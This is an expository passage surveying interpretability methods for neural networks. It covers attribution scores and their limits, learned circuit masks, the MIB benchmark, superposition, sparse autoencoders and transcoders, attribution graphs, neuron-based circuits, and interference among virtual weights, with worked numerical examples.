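An example with one input shows why. Let x = 1, with a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. The function f(x) = x has a score of 1 and is rising at x = 1. A function that climbs from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls to 1 at x = 1, also has a score of 1, but it is falling at x = 1. The score alone can't distinguish the two functions, but the plain gradient can, because it is 1 for the first and −2 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. It offers no such guarantee for larger changes.

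A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the input would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that small changes to the input have no effect. Conversely, each unit in the redundant pair scores ½ although small changes to either do nothing. The scores are still valid as a division of the total change from the baseline, but they can mislead people who use them to answer a different question.

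The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models, so real trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tried to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better than chance on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

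They recommend defining the task precisely and then using a method that optimises it directly. The simplest such method is to change the input many times and record the output. They calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Another option is to score groups of inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even on very simple functions of correlated inputs, and that group scores can avoid the problem.

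### Learning which units to keep

Learned masks optimise the task directly. A mask gives every unit a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the unit computes its value normally, at 0 it takes its value from the counterfactual prompt, and in between it takes a blend of the two. Gradient descent adjusts the mask so that the model keeps its original answer with few units intact. Unlike patching, this tests many units together, so it can account for redundancy.

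Older methods add a penalty to the loss to keep the mask small. The strength of the penalty needs careful tuning, and each circuit size needs its own training run. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns one ranking for all sizes. Like the Russian dolls it is named after, each circuit fits inside the next larger one. Every unit H has a score s_H, which starts at 0. Each training step then goes as follows:

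1. Draw a budget k at random from 1 to n − 1, where n is the number of units, and draw a pair of prompts.
2. Turn the scores into a mask, α_H = σ(s_H + c). Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and c is the number that makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with each unit set to α_H times the value it computes plus (1 − α_H) times its value on the counterfactual prompt.
4. Measure how well the model kept its original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

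Step 2 is a soft version of choosing the k highest scores. With four units scoring 2, 2, −2 and −2, a budget of 2 gives the mask 0.88, 0.88, 0.12, 0.12. A budget of 1 gives 0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.02, and a budget of 3 gives 0.98, 0.98, 0.52, 0.52. Every mask value rises with the budget, so no unit is kept at a small budget and dropped at a larger one.

For ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, the update in step 4 is

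s_H ← s_H − η · α_H(1 − α_H) · (g_H − ḡ).

Here g_H is the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's value, multiplied by the difference between its computed and counterfactual values. This is the estimate from the start of the section, evaluated while other units are partly replaced. ḡ is the average of these estimates over all units, weighted by α(1 − α). A unit's score rises if restoring the unit would lower the loss by more than average. The factor α_H(1 − α_H) is largest at α_H = ½, so scores change most for units on the boundary between being kept and being replaced.

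The first update turns out to be a form of integrated gradients. All the scores start at zero, so every mask value is the same, t = k/n, and the factor α(1 − α) is t(1 − t). Averaging over the random budget is then an average over t from 0 to 1, which moves the whole network from the counterfactual state to the original one. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected change in the score is

−(η/6) · (IG_H − average IG over all units),

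where IG_H is the integrated gradient of the loss with weight 6t(1 − t) along the path. The formula leaves out an error that shrinks as the number of units grows. From the second step on, the units no longer share one mask value, so each gradient reflects which other units the mask is keeping.

The final scores only give a ranking. Adding 10 to every score changes c by −10 and leaves the mask unchanged, so a score cannot be read as a share of the output. The method is therefore neither complete nor linear, and the theorem does not apply to it. Its reliability still depends on whether the loss matches the question. The standard version also learns one ranking for a whole dataset, so it finds the units behind a capability but does not explain a single output. Arora and colleagues leave scores for individual examples to future work. They also apply the same kind of mask to the weight changes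 made by fine-tuning.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard comparison of methods for finding circuits. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" task), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It covers 12 pairings of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately, as well as easy and hard science questions. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, so all methods are tested on the same pairs of inputs.

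A method ranks the components, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top of the ranking at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Everything outside the circuit takes its counterfactual value. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of f as circuit size goes from 0 to 1. A second score, CMD, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. CPR rewards finding components that help with the task, so higher is better. CMD rewards matching the model, including components that work against the right answer, and 0 is best.

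In the original tests, EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. Patching every connection separately did not always do better than the gradient methods that approximate it. On indirect object identification, patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where EAP-IG had 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples because patching was so slow, and testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together. In a competition on the benchmark later that year, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

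Matryoshka Attribution then took first place. As of September 2026, its average CPR for ranking connections on the secret test set was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

Arora and colleagues identify two flaws in CPR. The first is that the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose that answer. CPR rewards this even though the circuits don't closely match the model. The area between a curve and 1 can't be smaller than the difference between the curve's average and 1, so the same circuits would have a CMD of about 4.6 or more, compared with about 0.7 for random rankings in the original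 tests.

The second flaw is that large circuits dominate the score. Circuits with more than half of the components account for half of the area, and those with less than 1% for only a hundredth. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness has to rise from roughly 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to the whole.

They therefore propose another measure, compactness. For each circuit size, they compute the share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one. They then average these shares over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. No circuit can score above 1. The table gives their averages on the validation set when the units are attention heads and MLP blocks.

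| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference times gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 points | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Older mask method with a size penalty | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients improved much when the number of points rose from 5 to 10, but not further at 30. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its CPR was 0.25 with 5 points, no better than a random ranking, and 1.37 with 10. RelP also scored 0.25 on that task in GPT-2 small. Its score rose to 1.41 when Arora and colleagues let credit flow through the attention weights again, as one would expect if the heads that redirect the name movers are important.

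Matryoshka Attribution has a large lead on CPR, but the lead almost disappears on compactness. When the units are single MLP neurons in Llama, integrated gradients scores higher than Matryoshka Attribution on compactness in seven of eight tasks and ties in the other. On one of the agreement tasks, for example, integrated gradients has a compactness of 0.69 and Matryoshka Attribution 0.62, although their CPR scores are 1.94 and 7.66. When the methods rank connections, as in the leaderboard result, EAP-IG averages 0.93 on compactness and Matryoshka Attribution 0.83.

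The random budget k is part of the reason. If k is drawn uniformly, half of the training steps keep more than half of the units, so few steps train the method on small circuits. Drawing k on a logarithmic scale makes small circuits more common in training. With that change, Matryoshka Attribution overtakes integrated gradients on average compactness for MLP neurons, but its CPR on the same agreement task falls from 7.66 to 5.73.

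## Choosing the units: neurons, learned features and attribution graphs

Gradients and masks can score any unit, but a high score explains an output only if someone can tell what the unit does. Suppose a neuron contributes much of a logit but also responds to Korean text, academic citations and web requests. Its score may be correct, but we learn little from it about how the model arrived at the answer. From about 2023, many researchers addressed this problem by training a second model to find better units. By late 2026, several groups were arguing that neurons were already good enough.

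### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The mixture above comes from a real neuron in a small language model, described in Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* (2023). Most neurons seemed to be polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

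The leading explanation is superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it, a network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Two neurons and three features are enough for an example, although the angles are wider here. Let the features have the directions

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87),

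where the two numbers are the activations of neurons A and B. (Neurons in many current models can have negative activations.) Neuron A is at 1 when feature 1 is present and at −0.5 when either of the others is, so it is polysemantic. A later layer can still recover each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.

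If features 1 and 2 are present together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the recovered values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half their true strength. This error, called interference, has little effect as long as features are sparse, meaning rarely present. Two independent features that each occur on 1% of inputs coincide on only one input in 10,000. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a more demanding case, a small network at Anthropic that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

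A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them completely.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a network has more features than neurons, no rotation will separate them, and researchers need a longer list of directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns such a list from a large sample of activations. For an activation vector x, it computes

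f = g(W_enc(x − b) + c), x̂ = W_dec f + b,

where g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU and b and c are learned constants. The vector f contains the feature activations, and it is longer than x, often many times longer. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero.

For the three features above, an SAE could use d1, d2 and d3 as both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, with b and c set to zero. It reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly from feature 1 alone. When features 1 and 2 are both present, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is half of x. Trained SAEs also have reconstruction errors, so an attribution to their features has to account for the part of the activation that the features miss.

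An SAE describes activations at one point in the network, but not the computation between that point and the next. An MLP usually sits between the features of one layer and those of the next, and its nonlinearity makes the effect of one feature depend on which others are active. A transcoder approximates the MLP itself by computing sparsely active features from the MLP's input and using them to predict the MLP's output. A researcher can then replace the MLP with the transcoder, so that the connection from one transcoder's features to the next one's no longer passes through an MLP.

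### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used this property to trace how a model produced one token on one prompt. Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer. A feature at layer k takes its input from the residual stream there and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of layer k and all later layers. With x^ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ and y^ℓ for the real MLP output, the feature activations a^ℓ and the reconstruction ŷ^ℓ are

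a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ), ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error between ŷ^ℓ and y^ℓ, summed over layers, plus the penalty

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

over all features i, where W_dec,i holds everything feature i adds to the outputs, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs hardly more than a moderately strong one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

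With a trained transcoder, the procedure is:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the scales by which it normalises the residual stream.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features, and hold the recorded attention patterns and scales constant.
3. At each layer and token position, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. These differences are the error nodes.
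4. Compute the direct effect of each token embedding, active feature and error node on each later feature and on the output logits.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The edge from a source s to a target t in step 4 is

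A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) adds up all the linear paths from the source to the target's input. A path may run straight along the residual stream or pass through attention heads. For example, suppose a feature on an earlier token has an activation of 2, a head gives that token an attention weight of ½, and multiplying the matrices along the path gives 3. The edge is then 2 × ½ × 3 = 3. If the only other edges into the target are −0.5 from a token embedding and +0.7 from an error node, the target's total input is 3.2. A single backward pass from the target, with gradients blocked at every nonlinearity, gives the weights for all of its incoming edges.

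Pruning is necessary because about a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand.

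One of these graphs covers the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Separate paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that already begins with N. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the procedure holds constant.

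### What the edges are exact about

In the model built in steps 1 to 3, which Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, as 3 − 0.5 + 0.7 adds up to 3.2 in the example. On the chosen prompt, this model's activations and logits are identical to the original model's. But this match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer the same way, because the error nodes correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so any part of the output that comes from them is unexplained.

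A better test of the transcoder is to run it without the error nodes that correct its output. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs and computing attention as usual. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's errors accumulate because errors in earlier layers change the inputs to later features.

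Even an exact edge may not predict the effect of changing its source. Suppose the feature in the example rises from 2 to 4. With attention fixed at ½, its contribution rises from 3 to 6. In the original model, the head might also attend more to the stronger feature. If its attention rises to 0.8, the contribution is 4 × 0.8 × 3 = 9.6. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but may depart from it further away. Step 6 tests how much this matters. In their experiments, perturbing features generally had the kind of effects the graphs predicted, with some deviations.

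### Explaining where a head attends

Holding attention constant can remove the most interesting part of a computation. An attribution graph of the "Mary and John" task would not show how four of the heads redirect the name movers. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that holding attention constant made the original graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output but didn't show why the model attended to that word.

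Their extension starts from the attention score, the number that a head computes for each pair of tokens before softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If x_q is the residual stream at the token that is attending and x_k the residual stream at a token it might attend to, the score is

x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,

where W_QK is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. An SAE can write each residual stream as a sum of features plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features,

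a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j),

where a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending token, and a_j and v_j are those of a feature at the other. These terms, together with those for the constants and errors, add up to the score. For the second "Aunt", the important heads combined a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at the word "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads had been compensating, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

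The same approach explained how Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand". The original graph showed features for "small" leading to features for "large", but not what caused the reversal. The attention scores of the heads connecting them depended on a feature for opposites at the attending token. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit" such as "faible".

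To know which heads to examine, researchers also need each head's share of an edge. This is hard to compute when the source and target are many layers apart. With ten layers in between, 16 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are 17^10, or about two trillion, possible paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. This puts each layer's MLP between features again, so the edges through it are no longer linear. The scores also leave out part of what determines attention. Softmax normalizes scores across tokens, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other token scored low, and researchers have to look for such cases by hand.

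### Circuits made of neurons

All this work assumes that neurons are poor units, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with SAEs were unfair to neurons. Many of those comparisons scored the coordinates of an MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. Arora and colleagues instead scored the neurons' activations, before the output matrix combines them.

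They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on four sentence patterns that require subject–verb agreement. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the units and 40 other pairs for testing. They kept the highest-ranked units (the circuit), set the rest to their mean activations, and measured how much of the original logit difference remained. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else. The features used for comparison came from public SAEs with eight times as many features as the vectors had dimensions. A circuit could also include the SAEs' error terms.

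Scoring activations instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. RelP closed this gap, and it needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the logit difference, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. RelP's advantage may not extend to other units, since it did worse than ten-point integrated gradients when the Matryoshka Attribution study ranked whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

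Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known attribution-graph study with neurons. The study asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that the earlier study had found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model, including groups for Texas, for naming a capital and for saying "Austin". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, produced capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

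Hand selection makes this result look tidier than the full circuit. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But the neurons are part of the original model, so their circuits don't need error nodes or a second model.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one consistent effect, because it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore examined what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the token "John". An automated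 description of the inputs that activate it did not mention the name.

To interpret the output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. It estimates how a small change in an activation affects, on average, the chance that the model will produce a particular token later. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This answers another objection to using neurons as units, that representations change too much from one layer to the next to be compared.

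Attribution is less convenient for facts, because they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related concepts, so people could still understand them, but no single neuron was responsible for the fact.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more broadly that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition, including one he helped discover. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but he now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he trained versions with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader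 concepts, such as cars in general, rather than for arbitrary mixtures.

For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which he calls poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes most apparent mixtures to functions that branch out during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as a single function.

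Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. They also ablated neurons and substituted activations predicted from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The 73% result is stronger evidence than the 95% result, because even a partial description might be enough to rule out random text, but it covers only strong activations.

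### The case for learned features

The best argument for learned features is now that they give a shorter explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a version of the Goodfire test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number needed also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

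The study also found that the original 92.2% figure left out a block of neurons that processes every token. With that block included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all of them together reduced this to 12%.

These counts are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement. They kept the other neurons at their mean activations and measured only the model's preference between two verb forms, while the loss measures everything the model predicts about the next token. A small set of neurons can therefore explain one contrast even if a full account of the same output would need many thousands.

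By comparison, a cross-layer transcoder has about a hundred active features per token position, partly because a single feature can contribute to many layers, while a neuron contributes only to its own. This comparison favors the transcoder, which loses much more accuracy than a 2.9% rise in loss. Arora and colleagues also did not test neurons against cross-layer transcoders on their benchmark, so the strongest learned features may still need fewer units. They object that Ameisen and colleagues never tried gradient-based tracing with neurons, only a version that set weak activations to zero. Ameisen and colleagues say that neurons could replace transcoder features in their graphs and still be useful.

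Older evidence from one network also favours learned units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neurons gave a less complete account of the network and were harder for people to interpret. If Cammarata is right about architecture, these results may not apply to current models.

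Neurons and learned features may also suit different parts of a transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also notes that a method for splitting the weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, neurons would be reasonable units for MLPs, but explaining attention scores would still require features of the residual stream.

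The choice of unit may depend on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without further training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that models had learned during fine-tuning, a further round of training.

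## Reading the final weights without running an input

Neurons, learned features and attention heads all have fixed weights, so in principle we could work out how they interact without running the model. This would be like reading a program's source code instead of watching it process one file, and the description would also hold for inputs nobody has tried. In practice, an ordinary trained model has many connections that do nothing useful, and researchers have needed data to identify them.

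### Virtual weights

Usually no weight directly connects components in different layers. The earlier component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the later one takes the dot product of the stream with another vector. The virtual weight between the components is the dot product of those two vectors. For example, suppose one neuron adds (2, −1) times its activation to the stream, and a later neuron takes the stream's dot product with (3, 4). The virtual weight is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so each unit of activation in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's input by 2. This is true for every input, apart from the rescaling between blocks.

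For whole layers, the virtual weights are the entries of a matrix product:

V = W_read W_write for the direct path,

V = W_read W_OV W_write for a path through an attention head.

The columns of W_write are the vectors the earlier components add, and the rows of W_read are the directions the later components read. The head applies the fixed matrix W_OV to whatever it copies. How much the head attends to a token depends on the input, so the second product gives the effect per unit of attention.

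The value of an edge in an attribution graph is the product of weights like these and the source's activation on one prompt. Leaving out the activation makes the description general, but it no longer shows whether the two components are ever active together.

### Why unwanted connections appear

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trace the problem to superposition. When features share a layer's dimensions, the connections between them must share those dimensions too.

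Suppose a model must pass five features through a two-dimensional residual stream and deliver each to its own output. Ideally, each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the others. One arrangement that Olah and colleagues' toy models learned is a pentagon, with the features' directions spaced 72 degrees apart. The virtual weights are then the cosines of the angles between the directions.

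| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight from feature 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

The model can suppress the effects of the unwanted weights by subtracting 0.31 from each output and applying ReLU. Feature 1 alone then gives 0.69 at output 1 and 0 everywhere else. But if features 1 and 3 are present together, outputs 1 and 3 each receive 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU turns into 0, while output 2 receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The model therefore gives 0 for both features that were present and a positive value for feature 2, which was absent.

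More training cannot fix this. If all five features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the stream contains (0, 0), the same as if none were present. Any other arrangement also makes some combinations indistinguishable, because two numbers can't separately record five quantities. Some of the unwanted weights must therefore remain, and training can at best leave ones that seldom matter. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because many connections share few dimensions.

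Olah and colleagues also trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version with more complicated intended connections, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not be enough to remove the interference.

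### All the connections in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a real but very small language model with one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million weights. They left out normalisation so that every virtual weight would be exact, and replaced the MLP with a transcoder with 4,096 features. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are logits for the same 4,096 tokens. Connecting all of these gives six families of virtual weights.

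| From | To | Route | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Features | Logits | Direct | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions | Tokens and positions | Attention scores of four heads | 104.9 million |

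The total is about 331 million, over 100 times as many as the original weights. With the transcoder's error added back, these connections reproduce the original model's outputs exactly.

The model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", but none of the paths to the output ranks "E" first. The top-ranked token is "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the path through the MLP. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The misleading weight from "IN" to "utions", mentioned in the first section, can only make the predictions worse.

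### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. It estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight, averaged over a large body of text. For a weight w that leads directly to one token's logit, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² p(1 − p),

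where s is the source's activation and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight to an implausible token scores low. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, nearly 180 times as much.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For a weight to a logit, the loss changes at each position by

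log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the token comes next,

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) if it does not.

With s = 1, w = 1 and p = 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 when the token comes next and lowers it by 0.135 when it doesn't. The weight therefore helps on average if the token comes next more than 13.5% of the time, whereas "utions" comes after "IN" 0% of the time.

Both scores depend on text data as well as the weights. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness. They used a billion tokens for helpfulness because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. They measured helpfulness for only a sample of the weights because doing so takes a lot of compute for weights that lead to features or attention scores.

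Sorting by effectiveness made the connections from "IN" much easier to understand. The weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". "T" and "E" now came first, followed by other continuations in capital letters. But sometimes the raw weights were good enough. One feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. Sorting did less for a feature that responds to the ends of French words. It moved the irrelevant Arabic tokens down the list, but some of the weights near the top were still harmful.

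Reading one family of weights by itself can be misleading, as a feature for line breaks in code shows. The feature's activation depends on attention to earlier code, which raises its input at line breaks and other whitespace. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it inactive on those tokens. Its largest direct inputs came from positions in the text, which alone would suggest that it activates at particular positions. But the positions also affected it through attention, and that effect nearly cancelled the direct one.

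### How many connections are left

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
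| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing 99% would bring the number of weights roughly back to that of the original model, but this did serious damage to its predictions.

A better score is unlikely to help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, or about 158 million if the same share holds across the whole model. Many of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of millions of weights are still clearly helpful. About 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has. These totals assume that the effects of removing weights one at a time add up, which they may not.

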